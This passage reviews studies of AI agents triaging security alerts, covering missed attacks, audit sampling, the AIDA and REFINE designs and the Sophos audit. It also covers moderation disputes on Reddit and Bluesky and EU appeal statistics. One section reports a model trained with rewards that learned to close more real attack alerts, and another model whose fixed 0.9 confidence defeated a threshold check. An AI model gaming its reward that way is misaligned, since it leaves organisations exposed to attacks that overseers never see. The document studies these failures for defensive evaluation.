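When the agent wrongly cleared malicious emails, the share that analysts missed nearly tripled. Its false alarms made little difference, and the six-point gap could be due to chance. Liu and Gao's language models showed the same pattern when they audited code. The analysts had reason to trust the agent when it cleared an email, because the researchers had told them that 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. They still caught 54% of the malicious emails it had wrongly cleared.

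### Results by type of case

Machines have the clearest advantage in recognizing harmless emails. Judging by Microsoft's larger samples, its agent and unaided analysts are about equally good at recognizing malicious ones.

Amazon's agent caught a larger share of staged cloud attacks than Begimher and colleagues estimate that experienced analysts catch. That estimate comes from the records of working SOCs, not from people investigating the same cases, so the agent's lead may partly reflect easier attacks or more time. The agent correctly dismissed 83% of harmless alerts about misconfigured systems, but only 61% of those about password guessing and 48% of those about malicious files, both below the estimate for analysts. The team blames the malicious-file result on logs that record little of what happens inside a machine.

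Direct comparisons of AI and people are more common for finding flaws than for triage. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, the best agent outperformed nine of ten professionals, and 82% of its submissions were valid. AI agents still raised more false alarms than people did. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that senior specialists kept an advantage on the hardest problems in a hacking competition.

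People probably do better when the answer depends on local knowledge, as with the alerts about students' tunnels that the South Florida analysts dismissed, but nobody checked whether the analysts were right. No one has shown whether people or machines are better at judging bug reports either, since Elastic and the Stevens researchers both scored the AI against reviewers' decisions.

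## Attacks the machine dismisses and nobody reviews

When triage software closes an alert before it reaches the queue, no analyst sees it, so no one can disagree with the software's verdict. Automation bias plays no part, because it affects how people judge the alerts they open. If the alert came from a real attack, the record shows it only as one of thousands of closed alerts.

Suppose a SOC receives 100,000 alerts, 100 of them from attacks. Its software escalates 60 of the attacks, dismisses the other 40 and raises no false alarms, so it is right on 99.96% of alerts. Analysts review only the 60 escalated alerts and confirm them all, so the SOC sees no mistakes. The software's recall is 60%, but it looks like 100% because the SOC can only count the attacks it knows about.

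Machine learning researchers call this the problem of selective labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on diagnosing heart disease from electrocardiograms, explains that it arises when an earlier decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. Medical researchers have long known a similar problem as verification bias. If doctors order the definitive test mainly for patients who already look ill, they can misjudge how well the first test works. In a SOC, the software being judged also selects which alerts get a closer look.

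Analysts notice false alarms because each one takes up their time. A team that adjusts its software in response to complaints therefore hears mostly about false alarms and tends to make the software dismiss more alerts. Some teams also narrow the detection rule itself. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) describes this change as permanent, unlike triage, which acts only on the alerts a rule produces. Activity that the narrowed rule excludes no longer raises an alert, so there is no closed alert to check later.

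### How AI agents come to dismiss attacks

Tsegai and colleagues counted such misses in ALERT-BENCH, a benchmark they built from replayed attacks and routine activity. Their main test uses 1,247 alerts from one four-day scenario, 225 from the attack and 1,022 harmless. The agent starts with a single alert, searches the surrounding logs for evidence, and must then dismiss or escalate the alert.

They compared five ways of organizing an agent, all running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025:

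- Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and answers in one pass.
- ReAct makes up to five searches, using each result to choose the next one.
- Self-Consistency runs three separate ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote.
- Self-Refine investigates, then criticizes and revises its own answer.
- Chain-of-Verification investigates, writes questions to check its answer, and revises the answer after working through them.

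The following counts come from the published rates.

| Design | Attack alerts missed (of 225) | Share missed | False alarms (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 91 | 40.4% | 1 |
| Self-Refine | 115 | 51.1% | 65 |
| ReAct | 116 | 51.6% | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | 122 | 54.2% | 3 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 158 | 70.2% | 69 |

The simplest design missed the fewest attacks and used the fewest tokens (word fragments), about 5,000 per alert. Chain-of-Verification did worst and used about 33,000. Begimher and colleagues estimate that experienced analysts miss 10 to 15% of attacks, but that estimate is for different alerts.

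Many of the misses followed searches that found nothing. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Direct-Prompt dismissed 80.0% and 27.6%, respectively. The agents often treated an empty result as evidence that the alert was harmless, although they may have just searched the wrong time window or used the wrong search term.

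Searching more did not help. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when no search came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results. The empty results may not have caused all of these dismissals, because some attacks may leave fewer traces, which would make them harder to recognize and also produce more empty searches. But on the 120 attack alerts where both ReAct and Direct-Prompt found records, they escalated similar numbers, 79 and 85 respectively. ReAct did worse overall largely because it ended up with no records more often.

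Dismissing an alert when the investigation finds no records is usually correct, which makes the habit hard to notice in ordinary use. Across the five designs, investigations that found no records led to 937 correct dismissals and 211 missed attacks. Attacks make up a smaller share of alerts in a real SOC, so correct dismissals would outnumber misses there by far more.

Self-review made the verdicts worse. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions, correcting 16 mistakes and introducing 79. In 74 of those changes, it had found no new records and only reread the ones it had. Most of the 95 changes were from dismissal to escalation, which raised false alarms from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 mistakes and introduced 132. It reversed so many correct escalations that the number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67.

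The agents also put no more work into dismissals than into escalations. The number of searches they ran before each type of decision differed by at most 25%. Four of the five designs found fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation.

The five designs often missed different attacks. Of the 225 attack alerts, all five caught 32, all five missed 26, and they disagreed on the other 167. A SOC that escalated an alert whenever any of the five did would have missed only those 26, but it would also have escalated 143 false alarms. Comparing several machine verdicts can therefore expose some wrong dismissals before a person has looked at any alerts, but not the dismissals that every design gets wrong.

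### Requiring more evidence before a dismissal

Tsegai and colleagues used these findings to design AIDA, a system that divides each investigation among four components:

1. The Strategist decides what to search for and commits to a verdict, citing its evidence.
2. The Executor, which is ordinary software without a language model, runs the searches and records the results. It lists an empty search separately from one that failed to run.
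3. The Adversary sees the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions or missing information.
4. The Judge weighs both sides and either decides or asks for another round of searches, up to three rounds in all.

The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. It can dismiss one only if it has evidence that the activity was harmless or has searched thoroughly enough to justify closing the alert, and a search that finds nothing is not enough by itself.

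In one case, the Strategist classified seven successful e-mail logins to one account within three minutes as an attack, with 95% confidence. The Adversary pointed out that there had been no failed logins and no logins from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

On the same 1,247 alerts and with the same model, AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and raised 12 false alarms. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5 to 14.0% for the five simpler designs. A perfect system would have sent 18.0%, the share that came from the attack, so AIDA added little unnecessary work.

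The debate between agents may not have caused the drop in misses. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the Strategist working alone missed four, the same number as the full system. The other agents cut false alarms from five to one and used more than five times as many tokens. In the main test, the Judge never escalated an attack that the Strategist had dismissed. It overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly dismissing a harmless alert that the Strategist would have escalated.

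The Strategist's instructions are a more likely explanation. They describe dismissal as the higher-stakes decision, tell the agent to try other searches when the first ones find little, and warn that the alert may be the only evidence when an attacker is just scanning. This advice suits the test unusually well, since 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from scans of a web server. The developers had also adjusted the agents' instructions using 170 other alerts from the same scenario. Giving the same instructions to the simpler designs would show how much the extra agents contribute.

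AIDA missed four of the five attack alerts that were not web scans, including one of the two in which the attacker was gaining administrator rights. Five alerts are too few to support a conclusion, but they include the most dangerous step in the scenario.

In a second scenario with more varied attacks, AIDA caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts among 337 alerts and raised two false alarms. In the one miss, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in a long scan and found nothing except the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge accepted the Strategist's dismissal of the alert because they had the same incomplete evidence. The results depend on the model. Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, matched GPT-4.1's score in the smaller test, while Llama 3.1 8B caught fewer than one attack alert in ten. The researchers did not rerun the five simpler designs on newer models, so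 the 40.4% figure applies only to GPT-4.1 in one scenario.

If its error rates held in the SOC with 100,000 alerts and 100 attacks, AIDA would miss about three attacks and raise about 1,170 false alarms, or 12 for each attack it caught. It would cost about $11,000 to run at the reported 11 cents per alert.

### Closed alerts and lost attacks

An attack often sets off several alerts, and a SOC may need only one to discover the attack. All 225 attack alerts in the main ALERT-BENCH test came from one campaign, and even the worst design escalated 67. An analyst who followed up any of those could have found the rest. The share of alerts missed can therefore be much higher than the share of attacks missed.

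*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested automated triage in a simulated company network modeled on Google's published descriptions of its own. The two-day simulation contained 73 attacks, and the detection software raised alerts for 39 of them. Canale had Gemini 4, a current Google model, triage the alerts. It reduced false alarms from 32.7 to 3.3 a day, but it also closed 21 of the 59 alerts that showed part of an attack. As a result, 12 of the 39 detected attacks had no alert left for an analyst to see. Newer models evidently still dismiss real attacks, although Canale ran this one at a low reasoning setting.

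One remedy is to limit which alerts the model may close. In Canale's recommended system, software that runs before the model gives each alert a risk score from 0 to 1 by combining related warnings about the same people and machines. Alerts scoring 0.9 or more go straight to analysts, as do some rare and severe warnings. The model may close any other alert only if its stated confidence is at least 0.9.

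In three simulations, the system's detection software found 127 of 209 attacks. Fixed rules sent 102 of those to analysts regardless of the model's output, so only 25 depended on the model. Gemini 4 dismissed none of the 25 entirely and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. It closed 109 alerts that showed parts of attacks, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. In three new simulations, the model dismissed four attacks entirely, so the first result was partly luck. The detection software was a bigger weakness. The whole system caught only 14 of 81 attacks of types that the developers had not used to tune the software's rules.

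A confidence threshold also works only if the model's confidence varies. Canale trained a small open model on labeled alerts, and it output a confidence of 0.9 every time, so the threshold never stopped it from closing an alert.

Further training with rewards made that model dismiss more attacks of unfamiliar types. It earned 1 point for closing a false alarm and nothing for passing one to a person. Closing an attack cost it 1 point, and passing one on earned half a point. If an alert has a probability p of being an attack, the expected scores are

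closing: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

passing it on: p / 2

During training, closing an alert improved the model's expected score whenever the probability of an attack was below 0.4, so the model could gain by dismissing alerts that it thought had a one-in-three chance of being attacks. Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts from attack types it had never seen. Afterward, it wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of them across six runs, some of which had a heavier penalty for closing attacks. Canale suggests that the scoring caused the increase but could not confirm it.

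### How many closures an audit must check

In live work, nobody knows in advance which alerts are attacks. A SOC can still look for misses by having people recheck an audit sample, a random selection of closed items. The difficulty is the number of checks. In the SOC with 100,000 alerts, the software closed 99,940, and 40 of those were attacks. The chance that a randomly chosen closure is a miss is

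p = 40 / 99,940 ≈ 0.0004, or about 1 in 2,500.

The chance that n checks all find nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one miss, this must fall to 5%:

(1 − 0.0004)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0004) ≈ 7,500

The formula allows the same closed alert to be drawn twice. If auditors never check an alert more than once, they need about 7,200 checks. At five minutes per alert, 7,500 checks would take 625 hours.

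A smaller audit can be falsely reassuring, because a sample of 1,000 closures would include none of the 40 misses about two thirds of the time. Finding none would show, with 95% confidence, only that no more than roughly 0.3% of all closures, or 300, were missed attacks. Since the software caught 60 attacks, its recall could be anywhere from 17% to 100%.

Finding a miss is also much easier than measuring how many there are. An audit of 7,500 closures would find three misses on average. If it found exactly three, the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 117, which would put recall between 34% and 88%.

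The example also makes the auditors' job easier by assuming ten times as many attacks as the 0.01% of alerts that the Illinois center could tie to real ones. At the Illinois rate, the 100,000 alerts would include ten attacks. If the software missed four of them, auditors would have to check about 53,000 closures, more than half of them all, for the same 95% chance of finding at least one.

A SOC can reduce the work of auditing by checking more of the dismissals that are likely to be wrong. In ALERT-BENCH, attacks made up about 18% of the dismissals where no search had found a record, compared with 9% of the others, so auditors would find missed attacks about twice as fast in the first group. They would still need to check a random sample of the rest, which contained nearly two thirds of the missed attacks.

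A SOC can also estimate its software's recall by staging attacks. If it staged 100 attacks and the software caught 60 of the resulting alerts, the estimate would be accurate to within about ten percentage points. However, it would apply only to the kinds of attack the SOC staged.

### A working audit at Sophos

At Sophos, analysts continuously audit AACT, the classifier that Turcotte and colleagues describe, by checking a sample of the alerts it would have closed. The system samples every category of alert equally, because there were about 4,000 categories in six months of data and a simple random sample would consist mostly of the common ones. To estimate the overall miss rate, the auditors then have to weight each category by how often it actually occurs.

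Sophos used this sample to measure a false negative rate of 1.36% while closing 61% of alerts. On past data, a threshold of 0.5 for closing an alert missed about 22% of those that analysts had investigated. A more cautious threshold missed 1.5% but closed only 34% of the alerts, excluding those that earlier versions had already closed.

In the six months of data used to develop the classifier, analysts investigated about 13% of alerts. If the same share of the 3.1 million alerts in live use deserved investigation, the classifier's 1.36% error rate on such alerts means it wrongly closed roughly 5,700. Turcotte and colleagues put the number at less than one per client per week. Most of these closures did not cause an attack to be missed, because other alerts about the same events stayed open.

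The audit checks the system against an analyst's decision, so it cannot reveal an attack that the analyst also dismisses. The system missed two security events entirely, both because of analysts' labeling mistakes, and these were discovered only afterward. Clients report most mislabeled alerts, according to Turcotte and colleagues, but a client can report only an attack it has noticed. The team suggests giving more weight to experienced analysts' labels and to categories where several analysts have agreed.

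The classifier also did fairly well on public data from the same collection as ALERT-BENCH, missing 9% of attack alerts while removing 95% of the queue. But in that test it received the correct label for each earlier alert within 16 minutes, as if the analysts never made mistakes, and the agents in ALERT-BENCH received no such labels.

### A rule that no known threat may be missed

A company can also test its software against past threats before letting it close alerts. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) describes such a system, tested on alerts from a large company's SOC. An LLM agent triages alerts by following a written guide, and another LLM step improves the guide by studying the agent's mistakes, starting with missed threats.

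The LLM reads 100 past alerts of one type and drafts a guide. It then revises the guide over many rounds, working on five alerts at a time. The system tests promising revisions on all 100 alerts, because a change that fixes five cases can break many others. In one run, a revision that got all five of its alerts right was correct on only 21% of the full set.

Finally, the system discards every guide that misses even one known threat and chooses the most accurate of the rest. If none qualifies, people keep triaging all the alerts. A guide can satisfy this rule by escalating everything, so its value also depends on how many harmless alerts it closes.

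Chen and colleagues tested the chosen guides on 150 later alerts of each type, using the model DeepSeek-V3.2. The results are averages over three runs. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

| Type of alert | Threats among the later alerts | Recall | Harmless alerts closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing e-mails | 66 | 1.0 | 34% |
| Suspicious programs on a computer | 60 | 0.807 | 76% |
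| Attempts to steal stored credentials | 19 | 1.0 | 47% |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 5 | 1.0 | 98% |

The guides missed no threats in three of the four scenarios. In the fourth, they missed about 12 of 60, although they had caught all 40 known threats in the past data. Two other methods of improving an agent's instructions, which had no rule against missing threats, did worse there, with recall of 0.49 and 0.58.

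The perfect scores are not equally convincing. The last scenario had only five threats, and a system that missed 45% of such threats would still have a 5% chance of catching all five. The phishing result is based on far more threats, but the guide achieved it by sending about two thirds of the harmless e-mails to analysts.

When conditions changed, the credential guide led the agent to escalate too many harmless alerts, which is a safer error than dismissing threats. Almost 88% of the later harmless alerts came from programs absent from the past sample, such as new security tools and newly adopted employee applications. The agent escalated many of these, and its accuracy fell from 91% to 54%, but it missed no threats.

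As at Sophos, the reference answers are analysts' everyday decisions, so the guide could learn to dismiss any attack that they routinely dismissed.

Because good results on past alerts do not guarantee good results later, the design includes spot checks of the alerts the agent closes. A single missed threat or a significant fall in accuracy triggers retraining on the most recent alerts. The new sample replaces the old one because the right verdict can change. For example, an address that once signaled a threat may become harmless after the company blocks it.

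The more closed alerts people examine, the sooner a spot check finds a missed attack. If one in 2,500 alerts the agent closed is a missed attack and analysts check 100 a day, they will need 25 days on average to find the first one. Until then, the agent will keep dismissing similar attacks.

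## Disputed rules and reversed decisions in content moderation

Content moderators can agree on every fact about a post and still disagree about what the rule means. An audit like the one at Sophos would not settle such a dispute, because the auditors would have to apply the same rule and could disagree about it too.

### Mistakes, vague rules and local standards

Some moderation disputes come from plain mistakes. On Reddit, a discussion site divided into communities called subreddits, volunteer moderators enforce each community's rules with help from bots. One bot enforced a ban on transgender topics by searching for "tren", and it removed a comment containing the word "entrenched". Hardly anyone who read the comment would defend the removal, so a second look is enough to correct it.

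Vague rules cause disputes that a second look may not resolve. Whether a comment is trolling, for example, depends on whether its author meant to provoke people, which the text may not show. Platforms try to reduce vagueness by writing longer policies. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, count about 3,000 words in the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,000 in Meta's. But longer policies also contain more definitions and exceptions, and readers can disagree about which one applies.

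Standards can also be local. One subreddit may tolerate insults that another bans, so opposite verdicts on the same comment can both be correct. Security standards can be local too, and Chen and colleagues treat analysts' labels as reflecting their own organization's standards. Large platforms mostly apply one standard across countries. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, studied 439 million moderation decisions by eight platforms and found that 99% applied across the whole European Economic Area. A moderator who knows what a phrase means in one country may disagree with such a decision without having misread the rule.

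### Disputed decisions on Reddit

In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) measured how often moderators contradict each other, using moderation logs that 24 subreddits had chosen to publish. Most of them discuss politics or other controversial subjects. The logs cover five years up to November 2022 and contain 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove about 3.7 million comments and posts. Bots made 44% of the decisions.

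The researchers call a case disputed if at least two moderators, human or bot, took opposite actions on the same item. Disputed cases account for 13.5% of all actions, which the paper describes as one case in seven. The share of items in dispute must be lower, at most about 8%, because each disputed item involves at least two actions.

Most disputes began with a bot. In 87% of them, a bot acted first and a person acted last, and in 93% of those the person approved an item right after the bot had removed it. About four in five disputes were therefore a person undoing a bot's removal. (The paper also says that 54% of disputed cases involved only people, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The human-only cases would need about 28 actions each. The 54% may really be the share of actions that people took in disputed cases.)

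Many of the reversed removals came from crude keyword filters. A filter for racist language removed a comment whose author jokingly called himself a "europoor". In some political subreddits, filters also removed comments containing "idiot", even when users were describing themselves, and moderators rarely reversed those removals. Alipour and colleagues see this as a sign of different moderation cultures, but the moderators may also never have reviewed the removals. The log entry is the same whether moderators accepted a removal or never read it. A similar ambiguity arises in security work when software closes an alert before any analyst sees it.

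Disputes were more common where the verdict depended on intent or context. Trolling made up almost 10% of the disputed cases with a usable reason on record, but only 5% of the undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and brigading (users of one subreddit going to another to disrupt it) were also overrepresented among disputed cases. Formatting rules, such as a minimum comment length, made up almost 11% of the undisputed cases and caused few disputes because compliance is easy to check.

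Human moderators who reversed another person's decision had moderated for an average of 51 days longer than that person. The researchers conclude that experienced moderators correct less experienced ones. However, 51 days is a small difference among people who may have moderated for years, and a senior moderator can also prevail because of rank.

### How models handle the disputed cases

Alipour and colleagues then tested six language models on 24,000 cases, 1,000 from each subreddit. Half of the cases were disputed, and half of each of the disputed and undisputed groups had ended in removal. The models received the comment and the subreddit's name, description and rules, and had to approve or remove the comment. The researchers treated the last action in the log as the correct answer.

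The scores below are for Llama 70B, an open model from Meta that did best overall. Each is the average of the F1 scores for approvals and removals, and tossing a coin would score about 0.5.

| Type of case | Score |
|---|---|
| Only people acted, and they agreed | 0.61 |
| A person reversed a bot | 0.59 |
| People disagreed with each other | 0.51 |
| A bot acted, and nobody disputed it | 0.51 |

The model did almost as well on bots' mistakes as on cases where people agreed, but no better than chance on cases where people disagreed with each other.

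A second test measured how much the text of a comment helps to predict the final decision. The researchers trained a model to make the prediction and gave each case a score:

score = log₂ P(decision | text) − log₂ P(decision)

The score compares the probability the model assigns to the recorded decision after reading the comment with the probability it would assign without reading it. If reading the comment raises the probability from 50% to 100%, the score is 1. A negative score means the text pointed toward the opposite decision. Disputes between people scored lower than undisputed human decisions across almost the whole range of difficulty, while cases where a person had reversed a bot's decision scored higher.

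Undisputed bot decisions were also hard to predict. Bots often act for reasons that do not appear in the text, such as the age of the account, and about 40% of the comments were logged because moderators had put a whole conversation under review. Some of these decisions may also be mistakes that nobody caught, in which case the model's correct answers were counted as errors.

Disputes between moderators raise a similar problem. If two moderators disagree, the last action records only which of them decided last. A model whose decision matched the first moderator's counts as wrong, even if most of the team would have agreed with it.

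Alipour and colleagues argue that better models may not help much because these cases are inherently difficult. This is only partly convincing, because the models were older and were given only a single comment, whereas moderators can read the surrounding conversation and look up the user's earlier posts. A current model with the same access might predict more of the decisions, but it still could not match both moderators when two of them had seen all of this context and disagreed.

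### Two models and two judges on Bluesky

Majumdar and colleagues gave AI models a platform's actual rules and then asked people to judge the disagreements that remained. Their benchmark contains 4,000 Bluesky posts from 2025, in four groups of 1,000:

- posts chosen at random
- posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labeled, for example as "rude", "intolerance" or "porn"
- unlabeled posts that closely resembled labeled ones
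- posts from verified organizations such as news outlets and universities

Two of the researchers labeled every post independently, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed well, with a kappa of 0.81. The researchers found violations in 2.7% of the random posts, 84% of the posts Bluesky had labeled, and 35% of the similar posts it had not labeled.

On the random posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 had an F1 score of 0.60 against these labels, while Bluesky's own system scored 0.22 because it caught only about one violation in eight. Adding detailed rules to the models' instructions roughly halved the number of posts they flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%, so part of the disagreement between models and people came from vague instructions.

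The comparison with Bluesky is less clear-cut than it appears from the scores because Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators follow. The researchers instead used the rules of the company whose software assigns some of the labels. They read the policy carefully, but Bluesky's staff may read it differently and judge some of the apparently missed violations acceptable.

Two open models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, were given the full set of rules and usually chose the same label. The researchers asked both models to justify their verdicts on the posts Bluesky had labeled and to quote the rules they relied on. When the models disagreed about whether a post was rude or acceptable, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen more often cited the exceptions, so both verdicts had some support in the policy.

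Two of the researchers then independently judged each disagreement between the models. They could prefer Gemma's decision, prefer Qwen's, accept both or reject both. Their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.27 on the decisions and 0.25 on which model had better supported its decision with the rules. One disputed post was a crude insult aimed at Christ and at the reader. Gemma labeled it intolerance because it targeted Christian beliefs, and Qwen labeled it rude because of the language. One judge accepted both answers, and the other preferred Gemma's.

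The judges' agreement varied with the kind of dispute. When Gemma labeled a post sexual and Qwen labeled it pornographic, the judges preferred Gemma's decision 89% of the time. When the choice was between rude and acceptable, they agreed on the better decision in only 40% of cases. Disputes between rude and acceptable matter more, because they determine whether the post gets a label at all.

The figures of 0.81 and 0.27 cover different sets of posts, so the drop does not mean that the judges became careless. The first covers all 4,000 posts, including 1,000 from organizations that broke no rules, while the second covers only posts on which two capable models had disagreed. The judges also had four answers to choose from. They were researchers, and trained moderators with access to Bluesky's internal guidance might agree more. Even so, a company that hired one such judge to decide which model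 was better could get a different answer from another judge.

### One reviewer, three reviewers and three models

Having several people review each post helps separate mistakes from disputes over the rule. If each of three reviewers independently makes a careless error on 10% of posts, at least two of them will be wrong on only 2.8%. A majority vote therefore removes most careless errors. It does not remove a misreading that all three share, and if the rule is vague, the result may depend on which three people vote.

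*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, estimates the share of all views that goes to posts that break its rules. Every day, software draws a random sample of posts, favoring those that many people saw or that look risky, and a language model labels them. The calculation then corrects for the uneven sampling. Pinterest uses the labels only to measure violations, not to remove posts.

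The company's policy experts decided the correct answer for each post in a test set. The researchers scored people and models against those answers in two unnamed policy areas. The table shows how each result differs, in percentage points, from that of a single trained reviewer. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable posts that a reviewer flags, so lower is better.

| Reviewer | Recall, area A | False positive rate, area A | Recall, area B | False positive rate, area B |
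|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
| Majority of three AI verdicts | −5.0 | −2.7 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | −8.0 | −2.7 | −7.5 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −4.1 | +2.1 |

Three people did better than one on both measures, so how well the AI majority appears to do depends on how many people it is compared with. It came close to a single reviewer, with an F1 score 1.8 points lower in area A and 0.6 points lower in area B, but it was 5.2 and 3.3 points behind three people.

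The individual models, all since superseded, differed more from one another than a single reviewer differed from a group of three. In area A, Gemini found more violations than the single reviewer but also flagged more acceptable posts, while Claude found fewer violations and flagged fewer acceptable posts. Pinterest keeps the underlying rates confidential, so it is unclear how many posts a three-point difference represents. The experts reviewed the test answers for area A a second time, which suggests that even their judgments needed some revision.

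When violations are rare, false positives distort the measurement far more than missed violations do. If θ is the true share of views that go to violations, r is recall and f is the false positive rate, the measured share is

measured share = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

Suppose that 1,000 of a million views go to violating posts, recall is 90% and the false positive rate is only 0.1%. The model correctly counts 900 of those views and wrongly adds 999 others, for a total of 1,899. The reported share is almost twice the true one. If the company knows r and f, it can rearrange the formula to recover the true share:

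θ = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

But f itself depends on how strictly the experts read the rule. Dobi and colleagues say that the model's false positives usually come close to breaking the rule. A slightly stricter reading would turn some of them into correct detections and raise the true share. When the same widely viewed posts keep appearing in the sample, experts decide whether the model made a mistake, the policy is ambiguous or a new threat has emerged. If the policy is ambiguous, they clarify it.

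### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (Council of the EU, 2022) sets out three steps for users in the European Union who contest a moderation decision.

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform that removes or restricts a post, or suspends an account, to send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must describe the restriction, the facts behind it, and any use of automation in finding the post or deciding what to do about it. It must also name the law or platform rule involved, explain why the post breaks it, and tell the user how to challenge the decision. Platforms do not have to send a statement for mass-produced deceptive advertising.

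Under Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act, users have at least six months to complain to a platform about a moderation decision, free of charge. This right extends to people who reported a post that the platform then left up. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make these decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". The original moderation decision can still be fully automated. Small companies are exempt unless their platforms are very large.

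The article does not explicitly require a person to study each complaint. An employee who approved the software's recommendations at a glance might satisfy its wording, though automation bias would make that a weak check. An appeal decided only by AI would break the rule in the EU, and Constantin reported that such appeals were a common experience among banned Meta users. The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's system for challenging moderation decisions does not comply with the act, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

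Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. It does not require them to complain to the platform first. The service must be free or nearly free for users, and the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and its members' pay must not depend on the outcome. Platforms must cooperate in good faith, but the decisions do not bind them.

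### How often appeals succeed

According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems in about two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced a platform's own terms, not the law, so most appeals are probably about what a platform's own rules mean.

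Platforms reversed a larger share of disputed decisions in the second half of 2025. Maynard compiled the largest platforms' reports in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* and found that they had fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints. The rate ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN, with TikTok at 46.2%. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not report their outcomes.

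Users took only about 15,000 disputes to outside bodies in those six months, or one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. Its *Transparency Report* covers April 2025 to March 2026. In the 2,907 cases where the centre's staff could review the content, they disagreed with the platform 1,714 times, or 59%.

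| Type of decision the Centre reviewed | Share overturned |
|---|---|
| Post left up after a report | 63% |
| Post removed | 52% |
| Account suspended | 35% |

The overturn rate also depended on the rule. The Centre overturned 70% of decisions to leave up posts reported as hate speech (1,006 of 1,433), but only 31% of decisions to leave up alleged misinformation. These hate speech cases made up about half of all the cases it reviewed. Without them, its overall rate would have been 48%.

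Some of the overturned decisions look like mistakes. Facebook removed an artistic nude photograph even though the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. The Centre recommended restoring it for adults only, and Meta did. In other cases, the Centre and the platform may read the same rule differently. The Centre's staff are independent of the platform, but they still have to interpret its policies when they decide whether it followed them, taking human rights into account.

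Far more cases, 7,378, ended in default decisions, in which the Centre ruled for the user without judging the content because the platform did not send it. Most of these cases concerned suspended accounts. Counting them as disagreements would raise the Centre's rate from 59% to 88%. Maynard points out that platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the complaints they decided themselves, but lost 85.5% of the disputes that outside bodies decided. Maynard suggests that stronger cases may go further or that platforms may judge themselves too leniently. Defaults may also explain much of the gap.

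User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, also found a smaller share of platform decisions unjustified where it reviewed the substance (72.1%) than overall (84.4%), according to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues, some of whom work for User Rights. The difference between User Rights' 72% and the Centre's 59% could come from different cases or different readings of the rules, and nobody has tested this by giving both bodies the same cases.

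Platforms often leave their moderation decisions unchanged after a user wins a dispute. According to the dispute body User Rights, TikTok followed the body's recommendations for almost 90% of the disputed content, while Meta did so in about 13% of cases.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the act provides to a "self-graded error rate". But the reversal rate can differ greatly from the error rate, because users choose which decisions to contest. Suppose two platforms each remove a million posts and get 2% of them wrong. On both, users contest 60% of the wrong removals, and the platform's staff judge every complaint correctly. The platforms differ only in how often users contest correct removals.

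| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals contested | 12,000 of 20,000 | 12,000 of 20,000 |
| Correct removals contested | 19,600 of 980,000 | 98,000 of 980,000 |
| Total complaints | 31,600 | 110,000 |
| Reversal rate | 38% | 11% |
| Error rate | 2% | 2% |

In general, if e is the error rate, a is the share of wrong decisions that users contest, and b is the share of correct ones,

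reversal rate = (e × a) / (e × a + (1 − e) × b)

We cannot calculate e from a reversal rate alone, because a and b are also unknown. Even if YouTube and TikTok were equally accurate, users' behavior could produce much of the gap between their reversal rates. YouTube reported 1.5 million suspensions for clearly unfounded complaints in the second half of 2025, over 90% of the total for all the largest platforms. It may receive many more weak complaints than other platforms, or it may judge complaints more strictly.

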